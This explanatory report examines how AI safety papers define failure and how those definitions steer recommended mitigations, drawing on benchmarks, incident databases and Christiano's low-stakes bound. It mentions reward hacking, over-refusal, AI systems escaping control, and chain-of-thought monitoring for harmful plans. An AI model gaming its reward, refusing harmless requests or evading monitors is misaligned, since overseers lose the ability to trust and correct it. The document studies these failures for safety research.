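# How definitions of failure shape the mitigations that AI safety papers recommend

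## What a failure is, and the three ways to respond to one

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm. Its papers range from theoretical work on the goals a system might acquire, through experiments that trick chatbots into giving forbidden answers, to proposals for new laws. Many of them recommend training the system differently, watching it more closely, restricting who may use it, or preparing for it to go wrong. These recommendations depend on a definition of failure, which is the rule for deciding whether a system has failed, including what to count and how to combine the counts. That rule differs from paper to paper. Much of the vocabulary comes from older branches of engineering, where the words had narrower meanings than they now have in writing on AI.

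### Error, failure, hazard, accident and harm

In 1995, Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, defined a system or component as failing when it does not or cannot carry out its "intended function" for a set length of time in a stated environment (quoted by Peter Ladkin in an article on safety terms). *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) gives the same definition but replaces "intended" with "expected". The change matters because users and bystanders also have expectations of a system, while only its designers have intentions for it.

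Whether a system has failed depends on a requirement and on stated conditions. Leveson notes in *Engineering a Safer World* that if nobody has specified or assumed any requirement, nothing can fail, because any behaviour is acceptable. General-purpose AI comes close to that case. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that nobody can properly assess the safety of such models while their developers leave the operating conditions undefined, because there are too many possible uses, and so too many possible risks.

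Scott and Yampolskiy treat an error as a static condition that may lead to a failure, which is an event. Khlaaf follows an international software standard that also counts a mistaken human action as an error, and warns that engineering standards use these terms inconsistently.

Leveson defines an accident as an undesired and unplanned event that results in at least a specified level of loss. People decide what counts as loss, or harm, such as deaths, injuries, lost money or damage to nature, and engineering does not settle that choice. The word "unplanned" also fits sabotage poorly. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies one of Leveson's methods to advanced AI, avoids the word "accident" to cover deliberate misuse.

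A hazard is a state of the system that, together with conditions around it, leads to an accident. Ladkin's example is an aircraft flying below 28,000 feet over the Himalayas, which has not crashed but could hit a mountain. Leveson's 1995 definition required the accident to follow "inevitably" under the worst conditions. Ladkin showed that this is too strict, using a toy system in which even the worst conditions gave only a 50% chance of a loss. By that definition, the system could suffer a loss without ever having been in a hazardous state. The 2025 analysis of frontier AI uses the looser "can lead to", which suits systems whose behaviour is hard to predict.

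A car's brakes show how these terms differ. In Leveson's example, a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes worked as designed, so they did not fail. Yet there was a hazard (a car too fast and too close to stop in time), an accident (the collision) and harm (the injuries and the damage to the cars). If a mechanic had left a brake line loose, that would have been an error, and the brakes would have failed when the pedal stopped working. The same failure might have hurt nobody on an empty road.

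Large systems can go wrong like this even when every part works as intended. When the spacecraft Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during descent, the legs produced spurious signals, as engineers expected. The software treated the signals as proof of a landing, as its specification required, and shut off the engines, so the craft crashed. More reliable parts would not have prevented this. Leveson points out that reliability can even reduce safety. A stronger tank bursts less often, but at a higher pressure, so it may do more damage when it does burst. Whether someone recommends the stronger tank may therefore depend on whether they count bursts or consider how much damage a single burst could do.

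Khlaaf applies the distinction to AI. One system requirement for a self-driving car is that it choose the correct lane for its next turn. A safety requirement is that it not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner harder than a set limit. A car could meet the first requirement and violate the second. Khlaaf criticizes AI developers for treating a system as safe because it does what they intended.

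Writers on AI also use "failure" outside its narrow engineering sense. Scott and Yampolskiy count Chinese software that blocks mention of the Tiananmen Square massacre as a failure because of the social harm, though they grant that it has exactly its intended effect. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) count any unintended, incorrect or unsafe behaviour of an AI component that results in immediate technical harm. Their definition includes weaknesses that attackers exploit but excludes existential threats. In AI papers, then, "failure" may refer to a broken function, a dangerous state or the harm itself.

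### Prevention, detection and recovery

A mitigation is an action that lowers the likelihood or the impact of a failure. Prevention stops the failure from occurring. For example, developers can filter weapons-related text out of a model's training data so that the model is less likely to learn it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, lists shared filters of this kind among its priorities for biological and chemical security.

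Detection means noticing a failure, or signs that one is coming, in time to act. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can monitor that text for signs of a harmful plan. This works only while the text stays readable and reflects the model's actual reasoning, so the Singapore agenda makes keeping it that way a separate research priority.

Recovery means containing the damage and restoring a safe state. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes this for an extreme case, an AI system operating outside human control. Responders first contain the system by cutting off the computers, networks or power it depends on. They then remove the threat, and only afterward relax the containment, because relaxing it earlier would leave the system outside human control again. Finally, they repair the damage, including any caused by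 the shutdown.

Which of the three responses a measure counts as depends on how a paper defines the failure. Suppose a model writes instructions for making a poison and a filter deletes them before the user sees them. If the failure is that the model wrote the instructions, the filter detected and contained a failure. If the failure is that the user receives them, the filter prevented one. Researchers using the first definition still need to find out why the model wrote the instructions, while those using the second may stop at the filter.

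Researchers have not given the three responses equal attention. Gruetzemacher finds that the literature on loss of control deals almost exclusively with alignment and prevention. This may be changing. The Singapore agenda has made societal resilience a separate research area, on the grounds that growing misuse and malfunction show that prevention alone is not enough. Resilience is the ability of a society or institution to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, similarly concludes that safeguards will probably miss some incidents, so developers should layer several safeguards and societies should prepare for the incidents that still get through.

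### What the field studies, and what it is for

Alignment papers study how to make a system's behaviour, goals and values match what people intend. Robustness papers study whether a system still behaves well when its inputs change, by chance or through an attack. Governance papers deal with the rules and institutions around AI, such as licences, audits and incident reports.

Researchers disagree about whether all this work has one purpose. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the simplest answer, the Safety Conception, which says that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. Research on biased algorithms, privacy and misinformation then belongs to the field as fully as research on a machine that might seize power. They think many researchers would accept this definition if asked but often speak and act on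 a narrower one, such as the Catastrophic Conception, which limits the field mainly to disasters from future systems, or the Engineering Conception, which limits it to work that uses the methods of safety engineering.

As examples of the catastrophic reading, they cite sources including an influential 2021 paper that defined the field with an emphasis on "long-term and long-tail risks", and the founding statement of the Alignment Forum (a website for safety researchers), which refers to perhaps the greatest risk civilisation has faced. These selected quotations show that prominent people and organisations use this narrow reading, but not how common it is.

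Harding and Kirk-Giannini give two arguments for the broad conception. First, they argue that the harms are continuous, since a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text its developers trained it on. Second, they argue that a field that ranks projects purely by how much harm they can be expected to prevent should prevent more harm than a field that first excludes all work on non-catastrophic harms, or all work that is not engineering. They respond to the worry that catastrophes would then get too little attention by saying that work on catastrophes would still come first wherever it had more merit, though they suspect that it does not.

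The practical argument is nearly true by definition, provided people can compare the merits. Its weak point is that nobody has good estimates of the harm to expect from an unprecedented event. A field that cannot make the comparison might reasonably adopt a rule that reserves some effort for the worst cases.

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, describe the same dispute from the side of traditional safety science, where safety usually means freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. They argue that in AI the word has spread to cover systemic injustice and human extinction, as well as milder harms such as those to mental wellbeing. They decline to say whether this is progress overall. The disagreement also extends to individual hazards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that an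 advanced system is safe, raises the question of whether a badly specified goal is a hazard in any system or only in a superintelligent one that is scheming.

### Five definitions and a claim about them

Anyone who writes about AI failure has to choose what to count. Five choices matter most:

- Failure as a rate: the system fails if it misbehaves too often.
- Failure as a successful attack: the system fails when someone makes it do what it should refuse to do.
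- Failure as a single catastrophic event: one disaster is enough, however well the system behaved the rest of the time.
- Failure as an unrecoverable state: the system has failed once no available action leads back to an acceptable condition.
- Failure as loss of control: the system has failed when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it.

Each definition includes a counting rule for judging a system from its individual bad outcomes. The rule may be based on the average, the worst case, or whether something happened at least once. Scott and Yampolskiy repeat Yampolskiy's earlier statement that cybersecurity aims to reduce the number of successful attacks, while AI safety aims to let none past the safety mechanisms. A safeguard that cuts successful attacks from a hundred to one is excellent by the first standard but inadequate by the second.

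This report examines the claim that a definition of failure determines what researchers can measure, which in turn influences which remedies look effective. In older engineering, for example, if failure means that a part breaks, engineers can measure the average time between breakdowns, and the obvious remedies are better parts and spares. Leveson notes that duplicating parts worked well for electromechanical equipment but does little to prevent accidents caused by software. A second copy of the Mars Polar Lander's software would have switched off the engines just as the first did. Khlaaf objects on similar grounds to AI researchers' use of failure modes and effects analysis, which examines how each component might break. The method assumes random breakdowns at known rates, whereas software failures are systematic and result from the design.

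Incident databases illustrate the first half of the claim. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) argues that the definition of an incident affects what people monitor, report, classify and investigate, and compares the definitions in use. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near-harms. The AIAAIC Repository defines an incident as an event that "becomes public", so it excludes breakdowns that companies keep quiet. A record limited to completed harms cannot show a safeguard working at the last moment, because it leaves out near misses.

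The influence may also run the other way, with authors picking a definition to suit a remedy they already have. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that two papers could report similar experiments while only one presents them as a contribution to the safety of future systems, and they expect that paper's authors to hold the catastrophic view already. In such a case, the definition explains how the authors present the work but perhaps not why they did it.

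Professional training could also produce the definition of a failure and its remedy together, because people use the concepts and tools of their own discipline. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, criticises the first International AI Safety Report for treating safety mainly as a technical problem with technical solutions, and finds this unsurprising because software engineers and computer scientists dominate the field.

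Counting how often a definition and a remedy appear in the same paper cannot distinguish between these explanations. Authors would provide better evidence if they chose a definition first and then tested several remedies against it, including some they did not invent, or if they kept the remedies the same and changed only the definition.

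## How to find the definition of failure a paper uses

Few safety papers give their whole definition of failure in one place. Part of it may be in the introduction, part in the instructions to the people who labelled the test data, and part in a column heading in the results. The vocabulary is an unreliable guide. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, drew 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks, and they point out that the same word may describe different problems and different words the same one. A reader usually has to piece the definition together, and six questions cover most of it:

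1. What is the unit: one output, a task, a whole deployment or a society?
2. Which event counts as bad?
3. What is the counting rule (average, worst case or at least once)?
4. What threshold separates an acceptable system from an unacceptable one?
5. Over what period do the authors count, and can anyone undo the harm?
6. What cause do they assume: a design error, misuse, the system's own aims, or institutions?

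### Where the answers usually are

You can usually find the unit in the methods section, in the description of the test data or task. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions with a scoring method) and found that 68% used isolated questions, each with a single answer. The unit in those benchmarks is an output, even if the introduction is about harm to society. If a paper has no experiments, the examples are the best clue. An author who writes mostly about a robot probably has a different unit in mind from one who writes mostly about a hospital.

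Authors normally name the bad event in the introduction or problem statement, but the definition they apply is in the labelling instructions or scoring rubric, often in an appendix. Checking it is useful because the same label can cover very different things. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks sharing a safety label, such as "bias" or "refusal", often ranked the models quite differently, with some correlations near or below zero. They do not treat this as proof of bad tests, since a concept like bias may have several dimensions. They also found that models that scored well at refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on tests of over-refusal, where the failure is turning down a harmless request. If a paper counts only harmful answers as failures, a system that refuses everything gets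 a perfect score.

A paper's results tables are a more reliable guide to how it counts failures than its text. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the 210 benchmarks they studied used the share of passes or fails as their main or only measure. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. Unless a paper reports categories separately, such a rate gives the same weight to an insult as to usable instructions for a weapon.

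Thresholds are harder to find. Yu and colleagues note that safety engineers express acceptable risk as a target probability of dangerous failure. AI papers more often compare one method with another, so the implied threshold may be only that the new method does better than the previous one. If a paper does set a threshold for acceptable risk, it is likely to be near a recommendation about deployment, with a word such as "acceptable" or "negligible". A number called a threshold in the methods section may be something else, such as the score at which a filter blocks a text.

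Many papers leave out the time period, although it can change the verdict. In a copyright example from Yu and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo failed 0.6% of the copyright tests in one benchmark. They multiplied this rate by rough estimates of how often users try such tricks, how often an infringement leads to a lawsuit and how much courts award. For a platform with about 3.6 million queries a year, the expected liability was roughly $10,000 a year. With a million daily users and the same failure rate, it would be 100 to 1,000 times higher. The quickest way to check whether a paper considers if the harm can be undone is to search the text for "irreversible", "permanent" and "recover".

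The way a paper divides up its subject tends to show what it assumes causes failure. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) has sections on malicious use, competition between developers, failings inside organisations, and AI systems that escape control. Each section ends by describing what mitigating that risk would look like, so the remedies are also grouped by cause. Some authors reject the search for a single cause. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) look at properties of the wider system, such as how tightly its parts depend on one another. They also checked 92 incidents in a public database and found some malicious intent in only 8. The database may not be representative, but the figure is a useful check on a paper that assumes failures come from misuse.

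### A worked example from 2016

Amodei, Olah and colleagues wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) for machine learning researchers, years before chatbots were widely used. Much of the paper is about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The running example is an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" looks at failures of a single machine learning system doing a task. It calls these failures accidents, and describes an accident as a case where a designer had an objective in mind but the system produced "harmful and unexpected results". An accident must therefore be both harmful and different from what the designer intended, so a harm that the designer foresaw and accepted doesn't count. Amodei and colleagues say they strongly support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy,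 but they treat accidents as a separate class of problem.

They assume that the cause lies in the technical process, and they sort their five problems by where that process went wrong:

- The designer wrote down the wrong objective. A robot that earns reward only for moving a box may knock over a vase on the way (a negative side effect). One that earns reward for seeing no mess may close its eyes (reward hacking).
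- The designer knows the right objective but cannot afford to check it often. Nobody has hours to inspect every cleaned office, so the robot learns from cheaper signals such as visible dirt. Amodei and colleagues call this the problem of scalable oversight.
- The objective is right but the learning goes wrong. The robot may try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration), or use factory cleaning methods in an office (distribution shift, a difference between training conditions and conditions in use).

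The proposed remedies match these causes closely. To limit side effects, researchers could penalise the robot for changing its surroundings. To counter reward hacking, they could train a second system to search for loopholes in the reward. The robot could learn to predict a person's detailed judgement from a small number of inspections, do its riskier experiments in simulation, and ask for help when its inputs look unfamiliar. Most of these remedies are meant to prevent failures, but some are meant to detect them, including "trip wires", weaknesses that the designers plant and monitor so that they can stop a system that exploits one.

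Amodei and colleagues explicitly link cause and remedy in one passage. They argue that bad objectives have a general cause, since the same difficulties recur across many systems, and that the remedy is therefore research. For example, a robot that sees only part of an office cannot know whether the whole office is clean. They reject the view that a bad objective only shows that a particular designer was incompetent, which would mean the remedy is for designers to choose better objectives.

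The paper's rule for counting failures changes from problem to problem. For safe exploration, it discusses replacing average reward with worst-case performance, or with a limit on the probability of a very bad result. For distribution shift, the goal is a system that "often performs well" in new conditions and can detect when it is performing badly. A reader who applied either rule to the whole paper would misread the rest. The paper sets no general numerical threshold. It counts failures during both training and use. Reversibility comes up mainly under exploration: a small drone high above the ground may experiment freely because someone would have time to rescue it.

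Amodei and colleagues say they also wanted problems "ready for experimentation today". That requirement would favour technical remedies under almost any definition of failure, so the paper's technical remedies may not have come from its definition.

### The same problems in real deployments

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) takes three of the five problems and looks for real cases of each. It is a short workshop paper whose latest references date from 2020, so it describes an earlier stage of the field than its publication date suggests.

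For safe exploration, they chose two companies that collected driving data on public roads. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify her as she crossed outside a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. Uber managers could check recordings of their operators' behaviour but "rarely did so", according to US accident investigators, who named the company's "inadequate safety culture" as the cause. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver, after the system failed to tell the truck's white side from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system. Investigators named over-reliance on automation among the main causes and found that Tesla's way of keeping drivers engaged was ineffective.

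Raji and Dobbe's example for side effects is Netflix, which was sued over exposing subscribers' viewing records through a public contest to improve its recommendations. They use it to argue that the people who control a system sometimes knowingly put their own interests ahead of others'. They also count harms from building a system, such as poor pay for the workers who label its data.

For scalable oversight, Raji and Dobbe describe a cancer treatment adviser built with IBM's Watson, on which a Texas hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented access to patient records, so the system learned from guidelines and published studies instead. In 2018 a new drug led to a change in the lung cancer guidelines, based on a trial of 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. Raji and Dobbe suggest that machine learning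 does not suit some uses, and that IBM's genetics product did better because genetic data are structured and consistently recorded.

| Question | Amodei and colleagues | Raji and Dobbe |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One learning system doing a task | A deployment, including the company, its staff and the public |
| Bad event | Harm that the designer did not intend | Harm to anyone affected, including harm the company accepted |
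| Counting rule | Varies: average reward, worst case, or a small chance of disaster | None; they examine single cases |
| Threshold | None in general | None; the people affected should help set the requirements |
| Period and reversibility | Training and use; reversibility matters for exploration | From building the system to using it; little on reversibility |
| Assumed cause | Wrong objective, costly checking or faulty learning | Weak safety culture, over-reliance, unequal power, poor engineering practice |
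| Remedies | Better objectives, training methods and monitoring | Better engineering practice, continuing checks against real cases, and a say for the people affected |

The Uber case shows that these answers can lead to very different remedies. Amodei and colleagues list human oversight as one way to make exploration safe, though they warn that a system may act too fast for people to judge. Uber already had a person in the car and a way to check on that person. Improving the car's learning algorithm would not have made managers do those checks. But software that recognised the pedestrian might well have saved her life, so the technical remedy also matters.

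Raji and Dobbe chose their cases to fit the three problems, so the cases cannot show how often institutions rather than algorithms are to blame. Their strongest point is that defining an accident as a departure from the designer's intention excludes harm from a company knowingly trading away its customers' privacy. Analyzing the deployment instead of the system includes that harm. This is close to system-theoretic safety analysis, which looks for hazards in how people and components interact.

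In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) asked similar questions about the literature on existential risk, meaning risks that could permanently destroy humanity's prospects. They looked for its tacit assumptions, including how authors understand risk, time and probability, according to a summary from Human-IST (2026), a Swiss university institute. They found mostly speculative and human-like pictures of AI, and little work on infrastructure and corporate power. Much like Raji and Dobbe, they recommend shifting attention from the worst conceivable outcome to how institutions embed AI.

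### When the introduction and the experiments disagree

The most common mistake is probably to rely only on the definition in the introduction. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) aim to avoid "even a single catastrophic failure", but they measure the failure rate on deliberately difficult examples and the time people need to find new ones. They say so openly and explain that very low failure rates are hard to measure. Many papers are less explicit. A reader can avoid the mistake by writing down the definitions used in the introduction and in the results, then judging each recommendation by the one used in the results.

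Yu and colleagues describe the usual gap as a proxy of a proxy. Researchers turn an abstract idea of safety into test prompts, and then turn the model's answers into a score. Halving a toxicity score, for instance, does not necessarily halve the harm to users. They illustrate the gap with Claude 3 Haiku, which refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. Both rates look fairly high, but real users ask for sexual content far more often. Multiplying each failure rate by the share of real queries on that subject gives about 1 harmful answer per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 9 per 1,000 for sexual content, a difference of about 800 times. (The paper prints 1.2 per 1,000 for sexual content, which does not follow from its own inputs.)

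A score may also measure a different concept from the one in its name. BBQ is a widely used test of social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy produced model rankings closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. A developer could therefore improve a model's reasoning, see its BBQ score rise, and report having reduced its bias. In one analysis by Desai and colleagues, a shared scoring format also predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did.

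Some tests no longer distinguish between models because almost every model passes almost every item, so they can hardly show whether a new safeguard is better than an old one. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a well-known safety benchmark, found three such component tests, on which models passed 92% to 94% of items on average.

Nobody seems to have counted how often the introductions and experiments of safety papers disagree about what failure is, but indirect evidence suggests that the conditions for such disagreement are common. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language model benchmarks in which more than half rested on contested definitions or on none. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). These figures cover language model benchmarks in general, and safety benchmarks may be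 worse because, as *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) argues, safety concepts involve value judgements and depend on context.

### Asking authors to state it themselves

Readers would have less to reconstruct if authors answered standard questions about their own papers. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposes a 15-question worksheet for authors, the "x-risk sheet", which covers only existential risk.

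Authors first explain how their work reduces that risk. They name the hazards it affects directly, then any indirect factors, such as safety culture or the cost of safety features. Hendrycks and Mazeika included the indirect factors because they think tracing a failure back to one root cause misses feedback loops and other complex causes. Authors also describe a future scenario in which the research could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life. They tick boxes if, for example, the findings rest on strong assumptions or the method depends on human reliability. They then answer six more questions about whether the work also makes AI more capable, and in one of these they must name a way it could bring existential risks closer.

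The sheet sets part of the definition in advance by taking the bad event to be an existential catastrophe. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that such risks "cannot be tolerated even once". They measure reliability in "nines", where a system that succeeds with probability *p* has −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines. A 90% success rate is one nine and 99.99% is four, and each extra nine makes failure ten times less likely. For existential risks, they accept no level of reliability as high enough for researchers to stop improving it.

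They filled in sheets for five papers as examples. One is about training neural networks to withstand small, deliberately chosen changes to their inputs. In its sheet, they connect this work to a future AI system that exploits flaws in its objective while holding power over human lives. They also concede that the measure of "small" in the experiments may turn out to be irrelevant to that danger. This is candid about the gap between what the researchers measured and what they feared, but authors can answer all 15 questions without comparing the two.

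Researchers could soon win prize money for following this idea. *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, the announcement of an event at a leading machine learning conference, offered $50,000 for papers that adequately explained how they related to existential risk, and another $50,000 for the best papers. A prize like this gets authors to write down their reasoning, which gives critics specific claims to dispute, but it also gives authors a reason to find a connection. An imaginative author can link almost any AI paper to some scenario in which it averts disaster, so a statement written for a prize is weak evidence of why anyone did the work. The sheet does not seem to have become standard practice.

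Yu and colleagues have since proposed a checklist for benchmark designers that addresses much of what the x-risk sheet leaves out. Its 37 items cover topics such as which risks the test excludes, how uncertain the scores are and how they relate to real-world harm. Only 34% of the benchmarks in their review specified the risks they did not cover. They tried the checklist on AIR 2024, a benchmark that takes its list of harms from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. AIR 2024 fully met 7 items, partly met 15 and missed 15. Its documentation is clear about which risks it tests and whose rules define them, but reports an 89% refusal rate without a margin of error and does not discuss what that rate would mean for a system in use.

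## Failure as a rate

The most familiar of the five definitions measures how often a system misbehaves. Someone grades a large number of outputs, divides the number of bad ones by the total, and compares the result with a limit. Because the result is an average, a single bad output matters only as far as it moves the average. This is reasonable for a spam filter, but whether it is reasonable for a more powerful system depends on how much damage one decision can do. In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a setting in which averages are enough.

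### The low-stakes setting

Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions. Only the system's average behaviour matters, measured over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. A program that recommends music comes close to meeting this condition. The condition also requires that no AI system can quickly seize resources from people or corrupt its own training.

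Christiano does not expect the real world to meet this condition. It was meant to separate two problems that usually come together: finding a good objective for a system and ensuring that it never does something terrible in an unfamiliar situation. The condition describes the setting in which people use the system, so developers cannot meet it just by assuming that the system is well behaved. If their training method produces a system that can do sudden damage, the stakes are no longer low.

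The formal version uses three quantities:

- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the most that any single decision can matter. To find it, compare the best and worst outputs the system could give at one point, assuming that it behaves perfectly from then on.
- *k* is the retraining delay, counted in decisions. Developers can train the system on everything up to decision *t* before it makes decision *t* + *k*.
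- *T* is the total number of decisions.

The system meets the low-stakes goal if the total value it produces is within O(ρ*k*√*T*) of what an equally capable aligned model would have produced. The O means "up to a constant factor", and the examples below ignore that factor.

The bound comes from starting with an aligned model that makes all *T* decisions and replacing its decisions with the real system's one at a time. Each replacement loses the difference in value between the two outputs, which is at most ρ, so a system that never learned could lose as much as ρ*T*. A system that keeps learning makes fewer mistakes over time. For convex problems, in which the error has a single valley, mathematicians have proved that the standard training method keeps the accumulated loss to the order of √*T*. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks, whose training is not a convex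 problem, but has no proof.

Suppose a system makes 100 million decisions, the retraining delay is 1,000 decisions, no decision can change the outcome by more than 1 unit, and everything the system can affect is worth 100 million units. The square root of 100 million is 10,000, so the bound is 1 × 1,000 × 10,000, or 10 million units. A system that meets the goal therefore loses at most a tenth of the total value, or 0.1 units per decision. The bound per decision falls as the system makes more decisions, reaching 0.01 units after 10 billion.

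The guarantee weakens quickly as single decisions become more important:

| Most that one decision can matter (ρ) | Possible damage before retraining (ρ*k*) | Bound on total loss (ρ*k*√*T*) | Bound compared with the 100 million units at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 1 million | 1% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 million | 10% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 100 million | 100% |
| 100,000 | 100 million | 1 trillion | 10,000 times as large |

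At ρ = 10 the bound is useless, because a system could meet the goal and still lose everything. Yet most people would call a ten-unit decision small, since ten units is a ten-millionth of the total. At ρ = 100,000 the system could destroy everything before anyone had retrained it once.

When the stakes are low, developers can largely stop worrying about distribution shift. If the inputs change, the system may behave badly for a while, but its developers retrain it on the new inputs and it adapts. With ρ = 1, it can lose at most 1,000 units before the first retraining, or 0.001% of the total. Developers don't have to predict which strange situations the system will meet, but someone still has to judge what good behaviour looks like in those situations, because the quality of the retraining depends on that judgement.

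### Which remedies the bound favours

The √*T* argument assumes that training rewards the system for the true value of its decisions. If the reward is wrong, the system gets steadily better at pursuing the wrong objective, and retraining it more often only speeds this up. The first remedy is therefore a better objective, and finding one is the problem Christiano wanted to isolate.

Oversight is also needed, because people have to assess decisions well enough to supply the reward. Often they can't know the true value of a decision for years. Christiano therefore asks only that the system do as well as an aligned model, as far as anyone can tell at the time.

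Monitoring and retraining reduce *k*. In the row with ρ = 10, cutting the delay from 1,000 decisions to 100 brings the bound back down to 10 million units. Retraining ten times faster makes up for stakes ten times higher, provided that monitoring catches bad decisions at the same speed. Developers can also lower ρ, for instance by capping what a system may spend without a person's approval. This helps create the low-stakes setting that monitoring and retraining depend on.

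Some safety work looks wasteful under this definition. An input that turns up once in 10 million decisions and always makes the system fail causes about ten failures over the whole run and loses at most 10 units out of 100 million. Months spent hunting for such inputs before release, as Ziegler and colleagues did with their adversarial training, would be hard to justify. If one of those ten failures could kill thousands of people, the same months would be well spent, even though the failures would be no more frequent. Recovery also gets little attention, because retraining does most of the repair and no single failure needs an emergency response.

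### Harm in small steps

An obvious objection is that a situation can get very bad without any single decision being important. Christiano agrees, and describes a world so full of safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces spread over thousands of days. In such a world no AI system could seize power in one move, but things could still deteriorate in a thousand small pieces, none of which people understood. (Gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose their influence over society bit by bit, is a version of this worry.)

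Suppose that each decision in the running example does 0.5 units of harm that the graders cannot see. After 100 million decisions the loss is 50 million units, five times the bound, so the system has failed to meet Christiano's goal. But the graders have marked every decision as acceptable, so the system's measured failure rate is zero, and each round of retraining reinforces the harmful behaviour.

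So the objection weakens measured rates more than the low-stakes definition, which uses the true value of each decision. It also affects the choice of remedy, because hiring more graders to apply the same test would not help. The graders would need tools for understanding what the decisions do, and probably for looking at many of them together, since half a unit of harm per decision may go unnoticed in one decision but be obvious across a million.

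### One error rate, two kinds of failure

Even an accurate error rate doesn't show whether a system's errors are consistent or erratic, which matters for choosing a remedy. Suppose two AI systems order stock for a pharmacy that needs 100 boxes of a medicine. System A orders 106 boxes half the time and 110 the other half. System B orders 94 half the time and 110 the other half. Both are always wrong, and by the same amounts, 6 boxes or 10, but System A always orders too much, while System B orders too little half the time and too much the other half.

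Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used a standard piece of statistics to separate these two kinds of failure. They worked mostly within a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic, and they wanted to know whether advanced AI will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" that pursues no goal consistently. The method is to run a system many times on the same question. Bias is the distance between its average answer and the right one. Variance is the spread of its answers around their own average, measured as the average squared distance. Together they make up the average squared error:

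error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by error, with both summed over all the questions. It is 0 if the system makes exactly the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Orders (100 needed) | 106 or 110 | 94 or 110 |
| Average order | 108 | 102 |
| Bias² | 8² = 64 | 2² = 4 |
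| Variance | 4 | 64 |
| Error | 68 | 68 |
| Error-incoherence | 4/68 = 0.06 | 64/68 = 0.94 |

System A's developers should look for a reason it over-orders. Perhaps they penalised it for running out of stock and forgot to penalise waste. System B's developers could run it several times and average the results.

The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025 and are now several generations old. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), real software repairs (SWE-bench), and questions about a model's attitudes to things like its own survival. Hägele and colleagues generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. They kept each model fixed and varied only the randomness in its answers and, for GPQA and MMLU, the worked examples in the prompt. For multiple-choice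 questions, they replaced squared distances with a measure suited to probabilities, and found similar patterns with two alternative measures.

Their most consistent finding is that, on every kind of task, variance made up a larger share of the error on questions a model reasoned about for longer. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time it was asked about being disconnected. Since models reason longer about hard questions, difficulty might explain the pattern, so they also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer reasoning than the median for that question were considerably more incoherent, although about equally accurate. A larger reasoning budget had a much weaker effect, and it reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

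The results on model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and their remaining errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, larger models' errors were less consistent, but this trend was noisy. In a separate test, Hägele and colleagues trained their own small models to imitate a procedure that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

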